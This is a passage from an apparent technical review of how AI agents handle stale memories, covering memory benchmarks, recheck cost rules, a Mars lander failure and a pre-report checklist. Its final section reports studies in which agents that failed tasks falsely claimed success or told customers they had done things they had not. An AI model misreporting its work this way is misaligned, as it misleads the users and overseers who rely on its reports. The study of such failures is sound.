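| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.0% / 42.0% | 4.0% / 3.5% | 39.0% / 23.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% / 9.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0% / 9.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 11.0% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1.0% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
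| CUPMEM | 91.0% / 89.0% | 78.0% / 75.0% | 32.0% / 43.0% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score of any existing system, 55.2%. It usually recognized a changed attribute when a question pointed to it, but accepted the false premise in most cases. Qwen3.5 27B showed the same pattern more strongly. Four other memory systems, including Zep and Mem0, scored between 5.1% and 8.3%, slightly below GPT-4o mini without a memory system.

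The false-premise results point to a risk for task agents, which often write such premises for themselves. Like the request for a cycling route, a to-do entry such as "delete the old invoice tables now that service 4 has moved" is worded as if the old belief were still true.

Results are mixed on whether larger models rely less on old evidence. Qwen3.5 27B scored 31.3% on STALE, compared with 14.6% for Qwen3.5 9B. But *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) reports an effect of stale memory that reverses direction with model size, so builders who change models should retest for reliance on old evidence.

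Some of the spreading conflicts are also debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The intended conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a holiday could also explain the scorpion. The direct question allows for this, since an answer that expresses doubt is accepted.

### Whether better retrieval would be enough

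These failures may occur because the system never finds the later remark. Murshed's results for similarity search, which often ranked outdated facts first, offer some support for this. *MemConflict* (2026) compared six memory systems and found that the systems with better answers were often those that retrieved the right memory and ranked it highly.

When a new fact explicitly replaces an old one, correcting the stored memory may be enough. On one such test, *TEPA* (2026) reports 89.0% accuracy for a memory that revokes replaced entries and 63.0% for the same memory without revocation. A much simpler memory that kept only the latest value of each fact also scored 89.0%.

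Implicit conflicts are different. Chao and colleagues looked at what LightMem had retrieved before each answer.

| Query | New evidence among the 20 retrieved entries | Wrong answers when it was there |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 77.5% | 56.1% |
| False premise | 77.5% | 99.0% |
| Ordinary request | 67.8% | 78.6% |

Ranking could explain part of this. For direct questions, the old evidence ranked first in 88.2% of cases and the new evidence in 5.2%. For ordinary requests, the figures were much closer, at 25.5% and 20.2%, yet most answers were still wrong.

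In one experiment on the STALE scenarios, reported in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini only the relevant conversations, so it had nothing to search for. It scored 28.3%, so better retrieval alone would not have solved the problem. A further check on its answers, using the same evidence, raised the score to 67.3%.

Retrieval is still necessary, however. When Sun and He searched the full histories, they found both the old and the new passage only 58.0% of the time. The later remark often shares no words with either the query or the belief it overturns.

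### Settling the conflict when the evidence arrives

LightMem could have resolved these conflicts earlier, when it stored the new remark. In 60.5% of cases, the old evidence was among the three entries it compared with the new one. It classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, makes this decision a separate step. It sorts facts about the user into ten areas, such as health and mobility, or routine and transport. After each conversation, it

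1. extracts anything that may have changed the user's situation,
2. looks for older entries in the same area, in other areas that the change could affect, and in a small general search, and
3. has a model decide whether each old entry still holds, is stale, needs replacing or is now uncertain.

CUPMEM files the broken leg under health, then also checks transport, where it finds the cycling commute and marks it as stale. If it can tell that an old belief is unsafe but not what has replaced it, it marks the current value as unknown. Before answering, it checks the query's assumptions and blocks any that depend on a stale or unknown entry. CUPMEM does much the same job as a truth maintenance system, except that a model guesses the links.

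CUPMEM raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. On false premises, the score rose from zero to 78.0% for conflicts about the same attribute and 75.0% for conflicts that spread to other attributes. The gain was smaller on ordinary requests, where CUPMEM still scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system.

CUPMEM cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. Chao and colleagues chose its ten areas without looking at the benchmark's scenarios, but the areas suit facts about a person's life. A migration would need different ones, such as configuration, data, access rights and dependencies between services.

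### Checking the answer against what has changed

CUPMEM answered 91.0% of direct questions about changed attributes correctly but only 32.0% of the corresponding ordinary requests. Sun and He attribute part of this gap to unstated assumptions in the answers. For example, a weekend plan full of Seattle parks assumes that the user lives in Seattle, even if the plan doesn't include that claim.

The usual way to check a draft is to extract its claims and compare each with the evidence. When GPT-5.5 did this, it caught the stale assumption in 88% of drafts answering direct questions and in all drafts responding to false premises, but in only 38% of drafts answering ordinary requests. Prompts with worked examples or instructions to reason step by step lowered the last figure to 13%.

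Sun and He's system, StateAuditor, also works in the opposite direction. It lists what has changed about the user, then checks whether the draft fits each current value. In the latest version, a model supports each proposed change with one quotation from an old entry and one from a newer entry. Ordinary code checks that both quotations exist and that the first predates the second. A confirmed change can then trigger a rewrite of the draft.

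They tested this on all 400 STALE scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts from retrieved passages and GPT-5.5 grading the final answers.

| Method | Overall | Ordinary requests, same attribute | Ordinary requests, spreading conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages only | 39.5% | 63.5% | 49.0% |
| Earlier StateAuditor | 68.6% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| StateAuditor with confirmed changes | 73.6% | 80.5% | 75.5% |

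The latest version scored 5.0 percentage points higher than its predecessor (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 7.2). A control version with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the step that proposes changes, scored 69.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from that step rather than from extra computing.

Results on other tests were weaker. On HorizonBench, a test of changing preferences, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 45.8%, but the control reached 41.7%. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, there was no significant gain. The code checks only quotations and dates, so it accepted all 290 test proposals in which these were sound but the new statement did not replace the old one.

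A checker that intervenes too readily can also damage good answers. When the much weaker GPT-4o mini was the checker, accuracy on ordinary memory questions fell from 60.0% to 43.3%. The full StateAuditor rewrote 80% of answers when nothing had changed, mostly to add a question for the user. Limiting it to repairs reduced this to 3% and lowered the STALE score only slightly, to 72.3%.

### Returning to a job that others have changed

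The migration agent is more like a team member returning after an absence than like a personal assistant. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) adapts STALE's spreading conflicts to that situation. One agent leaves, four others change the shared work, and the first agent returns with its old memory.

TRACE compares an agent's memory with a record of what happened while the agent was away. It first removes entries that a later record explicitly replaces. It then scans the remaining events for any that might undermine an entry, and a model judges each suspicious pair of event and entry. If too little trustworthy memory is left for the agent's open tasks, TRACE blocks or resets the agent's return.

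| Model | Best alternative in the main comparison | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.9% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 30.0% | 52.3% |

The scores are not comparable with the original STALE results because the set-up differs. CUPMEM was not part of the main comparison, but on a smaller sample with Qwen3.5 122B it scored 80.6% to TRACE's 58.9%, while using about four times as many tokens. TRACE did not consistently help when new facts openly replaced old ones.

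None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% without TRACE, which suggests that some models now need less help, at least when the changes are listed in a compact record rather than scattered across 50 conversations.

### When an agent sees the evidence and ignores it

In STALE, thousands of words may separate the old remark from the new one. An agent can also disregard an observation it has just received. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied this in text-based simulations of household tasks. In one example, an agent sees a knife on the table in front of it, concludes it still needs to find one, and goes to search.

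They collected 100 such cases from small trained agents and measured what the agents believed at three moments. At each moment, they asked the model a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact and compared the scores (logits) it gave the two answers:

A = y · [(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no) with the history − (ℓ_yes − ℓ_no) without it]

Here y is +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. Subtracting the second term removes any general tendency to answer yes or no to that question. A positive A means the belief is correct, and a larger value means greater confidence.

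Before the agent chose an action, A was near zero. After it chose but before it saw the result, A was strongly negative, so the agent confidently expected the wrong result. The observation then raised A slightly but left it negative. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. When the researchers added a description of the true situation to the history, the agents' beliefs became correct and the agents succeeded markedly more often.

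These are unchecked predictions rather than stale beliefs, and they persist even after the agent sees the result. A migration agent makes the same mistake if it runs a command, gets an error and continues as though the command had worked.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, makes the agent write three things before each new action: what it expected the last action to do, whether the observation matched, and a corrected description of the situation. They added it to several kinds of agent. The success rates below are from before and after, on types of task not seen in training.

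| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 with ReAct prompting | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained on examples | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

The method helped the small trained models a good deal, but it helped DeepSeek V3.2 only a little when that model already reasoned before acting. Part of the benefit may come from the extra writing rather than from the comparison. The agent also sees the observation before it writes down what it expected, so it can adjust the expectation to fit. A harness could prevent this by having the agent record its expectation before the command runs.

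### From facts about users to the state of a task

STALE gives little direct evidence about whether an agent will notice that its goal is no longer met, because its dialogues are synthetic, the beliefs it tests concern users' lives, and each scenario contains a single change. Chao and colleagues point out that real situations may involve repeated changes, several linked changes at once, or gradual drift without a clear announcement. A three-day migration could involve all of these.

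A task agent has a large advantage over the assistant in STALE, though, because it can check the current state directly instead of inferring it from old conversations. The migration agent can query service 4, so it only has to recognize that the message about billing casts doubt on its note, mark the current state as unknown, and run the tests again. It doesn't have to prove from the message that service 4 has moved back.

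## Deciding which beliefs to recheck, and when

The colleague's message about billing gave the migration agent a reason to doubt its note on service 4. Most changes, like the registry's recovery, come without a message. With no new evidence, the agent can decide whether to recheck a belief only from its age, how fast that kind of fact usually changes, and what depends on it. It can't recheck everything before every step, because that would leave no time for the migration.

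### How a belief weakens with age

Suppose the registry is always either up or down. While it is up, it fails at a rate of a per hour, and while it is down, it recovers at a rate of b per hour. Let p(t) be the chance that it is down t hours after the agent saw it down. This chance rises because a working registry may fail and falls because a broken one may recover:

dp/dt = a(1 − p) − bp

The agent saw the registry down, so p(0) = 1, and the solution is

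p(t) = a/(a+b) + (b/(a+b)) · e^(−(a+b)t)

The first term is the long-run share of time the registry is down. The second is what the agent's observation adds, which shrinks as the observation ages. The formula is the prediction step of the belief update that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, for a world with only two states.

If an outage lasts 1 hour on average and the registry runs for 99 hours between outages, then b = 1 and a = 1/99.

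| Time since the refused upload | Chance that the registry is down |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37% |
| 3 hours | 6% |
| 6 hours | 1.2% |
| 42 hours | 1.0% |

At 10:30 on day three, 42 hours after the refusal, the registry is no more likely to be down than at any random moment, so the note is no longer evidence of whether it is down now.

The note on service 4 records a success, so here we need to estimate how long that success lasts. Suppose colleagues undo each service's migration at a rate of 1% an hour and nobody redoes it unasked. The chance that service 4 is still on the new database after t hours is then e^(−0.01t), which is 90% after 10 hours and 64% after 44.

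A claim that combines several beliefs weakens much faster. If the agent last checked all twelve services 10 hours ago, and changes to them are independent, the chance that all twelve still hold is

(e^(−0.1))^12 = e^(−1.2) ≈ 30%

The migration is probably not complete, even though each of the twelve notes is probably true. To be 95% sure that it is complete, the agent would need to have checked all twelve within the past 26 minutes.

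If a single decision would send all twelve services back together, the chance that all of them hold is 90%, and checking any one would settle the question for the rest. If the changes are independent, the agent has to check all twelve.

### When a check is worth its cost

An agent should recheck a belief when

(chance that it is wrong) × (loss that a check would avert) > (cost of checking)

The idea is old in robotics. *Sensible Planning*, a paper on robots that must choose where to point their sensors, calls sensing rational when the expected utility of the information outweighs the burden of obtaining it.

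Here is the rule applied to both notes at 10:30 on day three. The losses and costs are invented, in minutes of work.

| | "Service 4 migrated" | "Registry refuses uploads" |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the note | 44 hours | 42 hours |
| Chance that it is wrong | 36% | 99% |
| Loss if the agent relies on it and it is wrong | 600 | 240 |
| Expected loss that a check would avert | about 215 | about 238 |
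| Cost of a check | 20 (all the tests) | 1 (one upload) |

Both checks are clearly worthwhile. For service 4, the agent can first do a quicker check by reading the configuration's revision number. Suppose four out of five rollbacks change that number. If it hasn't changed, the chance that the note is wrong drops from 36% to 10%. Running the tests would then take 20 minutes and avert an expected loss of 60, so it would still be worthwhile. It wouldn't be if a mistake wasted only two hours, because the expected loss would then be 12 minutes.

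The rule is easy to misapply because the loss depends on what would happen without the check. By the numbers above, the agent should have retried the registry 15 seconds after the refusal, but the 240-minute loss applies only if it would otherwise never try again. If the agent has other services to work on and can try later, checking now prevents only a short delay. Similarly, a wrong note about service 4 does no harm until something depends on it, such as deleting the old tables or handing over the migration. The best time to check is usually shortly before that, with enough time left to fix any error.

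The rule also assumes that an unchecked agent would go on trusting the note. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, a system for scheduling an agent's checks, let the agent set a doubtful note aside instead. They use the same ageing formula as above, and value a check at

min{qℓ, (1 − q)g}

where q is the chance that the note is stale, ℓ is the loss from using a stale note, and g is what the agent gives up by setting aside a good one. The value is highest when the agent is in real doubt, and falls to zero when it is nearly certain either way.

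This changes the answer for the registry. The note is almost certainly stale, and if it is correct, ignoring it would only cause a failed upload, so a separate test has almost no benefit. The agent should upload the next package, which tests the registry anyway. For service 4, suppose that ignoring a correct note would mean repeating a three-hour migration. A check would then save about 115 minutes on average, still far more time than it takes.

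### How the next action changes the answer

The loss from acting on a stale belief depends on the action, so an agent may need to check the same belief before one action but not before another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of a shipping address stored sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. An agent can use it unchecked for routine documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable and decline to ship if it can't confirm the address.

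They also allow for checks that sometimes give the wrong answer. If p is the chance that the address is wrong and r is the chance that a check is right, then after a check confirms the address, the chance that it is wrong is

p⁺ = p(1 − r) / [(1 − p)r + p(1 − r)]

Suppose p = 0.28, r = 0.9, a check costs 1 and declining to ship costs 10. A confirmation then lowers the chance of error from 28% to 4%. The cheapest policy is to ship unchecked if a mistake would cost less than about 17, check first if it would cost between 17 and 206, and decline without checking if it would cost more, because even a confirmed address would leave too much risk for the check to be worth its cost.

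Rechecking a belief is useful only if some result would change what the agent does. If the agent will migrate service 4 again whatever it finds, it gains nothing by checking first.

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested a gate built on this reasoning, AMV-Guard, in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. It approved no harmful actions, and its checking cost was 33.9% lower than that of a static policy with the same information. Checking everything had the highest cost of the three and a harmful-action rate of 23.7%. The test deliberately included unreliable checks and facts that no check could settle, where declining to act avoids harm that more checking can't prevent. But AMV-Guard approved only 44.2% of proposed actions, compared with 62.7% when the agent checked everything. In AppWorld, a second environment, a simpler version cut checking costs by 21.3% but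 completed slightly fewer tasks.

### Where the estimates go wrong

An agent rarely knows the rollback rates. If it has watched one service for 50 hours without seeing a rollback, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is still about 6% an hour. If every service had that rate, the chance that none of the twelve services has rolled back after 10 hours would be below 0.1%, rather than 30%.

Deciding whether to recheck a belief often doesn't require a precise estimate. A rough guess is enough when a mistake would be far worse than an unnecessary check. In the example above, testing service 4 is worthwhile unless the rollback rate is about 13 times lower than assumed.

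The formula also assumes that all outages are alike. Suppose one refusal in ten comes from a withdrawn permission, which takes 100 hours on average to restore. The chance that uploads still fail is then 15% after 3 hours, rather than 6%, and 7.5% after 42 hours, rather than 1%. This is another reason to keep the exact error message.

Changes often come in bursts. A bad release may lead colleagues to roll back four services in an hour after a week with no rollbacks. An agent that assumes an average rate of change will trust its notes too little during the quiet week and far too much during the burst. An agent that finds one unexpected rollback should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that the other services were rolled back too, and recheck them soon.

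The agent causes some changes itself. While migrating service 9, it might restart a shared configuration server and return service 4 to its old settings. This raises the risk to service 4 even if the agent checked it recently, so the harness should also mark beliefs as doubtful after actions that could affect them. Checks can have side effects too. If the agent keeps testing the registry with uploads, it may trigger a rate limit that makes the registry refuse further uploads.

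Wu and colleagues tested their scheduler in September 2026 in a scripted world where paths closed and settings changed without notice. The agent used Qwen3 8B and started with 26 true facts. Without rechecking, it succeeded on 85.8% of the relevant steps while its facts were still true and on 6.3% after they had changed.

More checking did not always help. An agent that rechecked eagerly, with no limit, spent 70.7% of its steps on checks but finished 4.5 percentage points behind ERRAND with a limit. Without a limit, ERRAND spent 11.0% of its steps on checks. When both had the same standard budget, ERRAND led by 10.0 points. Its lead was largest when the agent's stored facts covered the least of the task, and small when they covered all of it.

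Part of the saving came from observations that the agent made anyway during its tasks, which required no extra checks. The migration agent makes no such observations of services it has finished, so it should use its extra checks mainly on those. Wu and colleagues also found that policies that gave each fact a fixed half-life did badly once the real rate of change no longer tracked calendar time.

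### How often to reconsider in Tileworld

Long before language models, researchers studied how often an agent should reconsider its plans. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by reaching them. Bold agents carried out a whole plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity, which took time.

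Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared and could switch to a new one.

For the migration agent, the registry can change within the hour, while the list of services to migrate may stay the same for all three days. With a single setting, the agent would recheck the list too often or the registry too rarely, so it needs a separate estimate for each kind of belief. It also has to budget for both observations and thinking time.

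### Whether language models take elapsed time into account

These rules are useful only if the system keeps track of time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether 18 models would call a tool again when an earlier result might be out of date. Its 76 scenarios ranged from published regulations to stock markets. Each conversation had three versions that differed only in how long the user waited before the final question. In some conversations, as in the registry case, a request had failed and the user later made it again.

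People judged whether the agent should call the tool or answer from what it already had. The researchers kept the cases with clear agreement and averaged two rates: how often a model called the tool when people wanted it to, and how often it refrained when they didn't. Random guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%.

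Timestamps made most models call tools more often, even when people thought a call was unnecessary. Models also called tools more in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, which suggests that they treated the number of messages as a sign of how much time had passed. Doing so would mislead a migration agent, which might exchange 200 messages in ten minutes and then wait all night for a job to finish.

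A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models. Further training on deciding when to recheck produced large gains in open models of up to 8 billion parameters.

More recent models usually look up the time, but some then fail to use it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five Chinese models in November 2026. In one case, a user books a medical check-up for May 6, returns on June 5 and asks how to plan the evening. The old notes say to fast and rest before the appointment, and nothing records whether the user went.

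Four of the models showed their reasoning. When the prompt didn't give the date, they checked the clock in 105 of 112 conversations that resumed after the appointment. In 342 of 346 responses across three ways of obtaining the time, they noted in their reasoning that the date had passed, but in 116 of those responses they still treated the appointment as upcoming.

| Model | Noted that the date had passed, but still treated the event as upcoming |
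|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58 of 87 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53 of 88 |
| hy3 | 5 of 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 84 |

When Su and colleagues supplied the clock reading automatically, the models wrongly treated the appointment as upcoming more often after a longer absence, in 30 of 93 cases after 120 days compared with 18 of 93 after 30 days.

Stating the conclusion outright worked much better. In matched cases, the error fell from 73 of 123 to zero when the prompt gave both dates and stated whether the appointment had passed. But 54% of the answers with this information used words associated with completion, though some were hedged. An agent can similarly assume at 8 a.m. that a backup ran because it was due at midnight.

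Having the harness calculate ages and expiry dates is therefore safer than leaving this to the model. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to use elapsed time, but recommends ordinary code for simple expiry checks. Its version of Qwen2.5 3B that received the time through a separate input chose the right action in 93.1% of cases, compared with 98.9% for a version trained with timestamps in its prompt. On day three, the harness could write "last observed 42 hours ago, recheck before relying on this" beside the registry note.

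### Which memories agents choose to check

Even with the right information, an agent may use its checks on the wrong beliefs. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, August 2026) studies this using a memory that rules out an option the agent will later need.

In the main scenario, an agent handles growth for a software company and inherits six one-line memories, each linked to its source record. According to one, a discount brought in new customers but reduced renewals, and should not be used again. On day 76, the agent may read the sources of two memories, and states which action it currently intends to take. On day 79, a competitor cuts its prices again, which makes the discount tempting, and the agent has to decide without any more checks.

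Half of the runs include a newer record, from day 68, in which the warning is withdrawn because the fall in renewals was an error in the analysis, and the discount is approved. An agent that requests the source of the discount memory also receives this correction, so it can miss the correction only by checking something else. Nakayashiki counted a decision as correct if it agreed with the current record.

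The primary run had 1,800 episodes with six models: Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. The models checked the discount memory in 20.1% of episodes, although choosing two memories at random would have included it 33.3% of the time. When the same memory had no warning, they checked it in 66.9% of episodes.

Agents that chose what to check still followed the warning in 77.3% of episodes after it had been withdrawn. All 32 agents that checked the discount memory saw the correction and made the correct decision, compared with 2 of the 118 that didn't check it.

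Nakayashiki then replaced one of the agent's two choices with the discount memory, without increasing the number of checks. Correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Later runs gave similar results.

| Run | Correct with the agent's own checks | Correct with one check redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| New wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Choosing a supplier, original text | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
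| Choosing a supplier, corrected text | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Conditions run in mixed order | 24 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

The original supplier scenario was flawed because it left three days to replace a supplier when, according to the records, bringing in a new one took six weeks. Some agents therefore had a good reason to refuse. The ten other models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, brought the total to sixteen.

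Models differed widely in how often they failed to check the stale memory. In the mixed panel, Grok 4.6 skipped it in 12% of episodes, while gpt-oss-120b and Hunyuan HY3 never checked it. Redirecting a check helped most with the models that had skipped it most often.

Receiving an unrequested record made little difference by itself. When Nakayashiki supplied an irrelevant record instead and left all requests for the discount source in place, agents made 35 correct decisions out of 150, compared with 24 when they chose for themselves. Redirecting a check did no harm when the warning was still valid.

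The experiments don't establish why agents avoided the warning. Nakayashiki's earlier work found that agents mostly check memories that support their current plan, and on day 76 almost none of the plans involved the discount. If an agent plans around a warning, checking it may never seem worthwhile.

### Why dates did not help but a simple rule did

Showing agents that a memory's source has changed may not make them more likely to check that memory. In a further experiment, Nakayashiki added the date of the latest source record to each of six memories. Three of the memories had newer source records, but only one of these records contradicted its memory. The share of agents that checked the discount memory was 19.3% without dates and 15.3% with them, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval for the change −11.3 to +3.3 points).

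The dates did have some effect. Checks of the memory about simplifying signup, which also had a newer record, rose from 61.3% to 77.3%, but that was already a popular choice. A newer date makes it more likely that a memory is wrong but doesn't show whether the error would affect the decision, and the recheck rule needs both. The result also doesn't rule out a small benefit, which the prompt may have hidden by promising the "original" record for each memory.

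A one-sentence rule worked far better. It told agents to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on one of the available options. Nakayashiki tested it with three such memories, without telling the agents which one was stale.

With two checks, the share of agents that checked the stale memory rose from 10.0% to 99.7%, and correct decisions rose from 16 to 150 out of 150. With only one check, the share rose from 0.3% to 43.7%. Choosing at random among the three limits would have given 33%, so the rule narrowed the search but didn't identify the stale memory reliably. A rule of similar form, to prefer the oldest memories, had no effect.

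Dates became useful when combined with the rule. When Nakayashiki told agents to look for a memory that stated a limit and had a newer source record, 98.7% found the stale memory in a single check. Only one memory met both conditions, so this mainly shows that the models could follow the instruction. Still, a harness that stores provenance could apply the same filter itself.

A larger budget also reduced the problem, in the original set of six memories.

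| Checks allowed | Checked the stale memory | Expected from random choice | Gain in correct decisions from redirecting one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | not tested |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 76.7 points |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 54.0 points |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 10.7 points |

With four checks, the models chose the warning more often than chance, so they were giving it a low priority rather than avoiding it altogether. This matters most when checks are scarce, and a real agent may have hundreds of memories but time to check only a few.

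Nakayashiki wrote these scenarios so that the neglected memory would be both wrong and important. They show what happens in that situation but not how often it arises, and an agent that usually leaves old warnings alone may be acting reasonably if few of them ever change. The redirected check also relied on knowing which memory was stale, which an agent at work doesn't know. An agent could use the rule about limits in practice, but Nakayashiki tested it only where the stale limit applied to the most tempting option. If it had applied to something else, the agent might have used its checks on limits that were still valid.

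The rule is also designed for only one of the migration agent's two errors. The agent would check "Registry refuses uploads" because it describes a limit. "Service 4 migrated" does not describe a limit, so an agent that followed the rule strictly would check it last.

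## Checking before reporting a goal as met

In December 1999, NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander during the descent to the surface. The most probable cause is that the software relied on a stored signal that the lander had already touched down. Casani (2000), who chaired the board that investigated the loss, explained in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* that each of the three legs had a sensor to detect the ground, and that contact was meant to trigger engine shutdown.

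1. The legs unfolded while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. In ground tests, unfolding them briefly set off the touchdown sensors.
2. The software accepted a signal as a touchdown if it lasted for two readings in a row. Most of the signals in the tests lasted that long, so at least one of the three legs almost certainly produced one.
3. The designers intended the software to ignore touchdown signals until the landing logic switched on at 40 metres. They had not implemented this properly, and the software kept the false signal.
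4. At 40 metres, the landing logic would have read the stored signal and cut the engines.

The lander would then have been falling at about 13 metres a second. Without thrust, it would have sped up under Mars's gravity (3.7 m/s²) over the last 40 metres and hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 metres a second, instead of the planned 2.4.

No flight data confirm this, because the lander was not designed to transmit during its descent. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000) concluded that the engines almost certainly shut down early if the lander reached its final descent, but nobody knows whether it did.

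The touchdown signal was false from the start, so it was not a stale belief, but the same remedy applies. The signal was harmless when the legs unfolded and became dangerous only because the software kept it. Because the signal was brief, a fresh reading at 40 metres would almost certainly have shown that the legs were not touching anything.

The engineers could have found the fault when they tested the whole landing system on the ground, but a design error had left the touchdown sensors wired incorrectly, which kept the false signals from appearing. Nobody repeated the test with correct wiring, so the result didn't apply to the lander that flew.

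### Five steps before the report

An agent drops a goal once it believes the goal is met, so it has to test that belief before it reports. The final check has five steps.

1. Write the goal as a condition on the world. "Migrate the services" describes work, and an agent can do all the work without producing the result. The condition should name what must be true, of which things and at what time. It is best to write it before starting, when there is no finished work to defend.
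2. Discard evidence older than the last relevant change. A relevant change is anything that could have affected the condition, including the agent's own actions. The old results can stay in memory as history, but they no longer count as proof. If the agent doesn't know when the last change happened, it should count only what it observes during the final check.
3. Observe the final state after the last action. A command that returns "success" shows that the command ran. The agent still has to look at the thing the command was supposed to change.
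4. Test all the parts together, because parts that work separately can fail in combination.
5. If it is a maintenance goal, keep monitoring. A passed check then means that there is nothing to do for now.

On the lander, the second step would have been to clear the stored signal when the landing logic switched on. According to the Assessment Team, the software requirements did not include clearing false signals before using the sensors.

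### The final check on service 4

On the afternoon of day three, the migration agent finishes service 12. Its notes now list all twelve services as migrated, and it is about to report that the job is done.

The agent should test that, at handover, the live copy of every service reads from and writes to the new database and nothing uses the old one. At 15:40, while working on service 12, the agent restarted a shared configuration server. That restart could have changed any service's settings, so none of the earlier test results is still proof, including the day-one result for service 4.

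The agent then queries the old database for a list of connected programs, which takes seconds and covers all twelve services. Billing is on the list, and service 4 belongs to billing. The agent also runs the twelve sets of tests in parallel, so that no result is much more than 20 minutes old when the last one arrives. The tests are still necessary because a service that connects only at midnight wouldn't appear on the list. They must also record which database they reached, since service 4 could pass all 212 tests on the old one.

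Testing the parts together can reveal further problems. Suppose service 4 writes invoices and service 5 looks up the customers on them. Each passes its own tests, but if they use different databases, an invoice for a new customer will fail. To catch this, the agent should create a customer, issue an invoice and read it back. *Interlock* (Hao, He et al., 2026) describes this as a general weakness of agents on long tasks, where they may meet each requirement without maintaining the relationships between them. Training on tasks generated around such dependencies raised two models' pass rates on AutomationBench, an outside test, by 4.0 to 4.5 percentage points.

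The check shows that the goal is not met, but that doesn't mean the agent should migrate service 4 again. A colleague moved it back because invoices were not loading, and migrating it again could cause the same problem. The agent should find out what went wrong, or report that eleven services were migrated and one was rolled back.

If the agent had been told to keep the services on the new database for a month, it would need to repeat the check throughout that month. The harness could run the connection query every hour and start the agent only when something appears on the list. Even for a one-off handover, somebody could still change a service between the check and the report.

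### How often agents report success falsely

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents that fail a task claim to have succeeded. One set of runs came from AppWorld, a simulation of personal apps such as shopping, payments and music. At the end of a task, the agent can record "success" or "fail" in a database, and automated tests then check whether the apps are in the right state.

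Of 1,879 failed runs in which the agent wrote a final status, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". This figure covers only two agent designs, because two others wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. It also excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status. The models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 3 and DeepSeekCoder) were old by 2026, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

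In a typical false success, the agent made many requests to read data and few or none to change it, then claimed it had met the goal. In honest failures, the agent more often retried a change that had not worked. False claims were more common among failures on easy tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest ones (70.1%).

Advani found lower but still substantial rates of false success with newer models on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. In 616 of these failures (35.6% of failures, or about 6% of all runs), the agent told the customer that it had done something it had not done. These false successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, the lowest share, and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's, the highest. In its written reasoning, Qwen tended to argue that the action should have worked, without checking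 that it had.

The share was nearly half for airline and retail tasks but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of things. A second observer may well discourage false claims, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom was the only domain with one and differs from the others in further ways.

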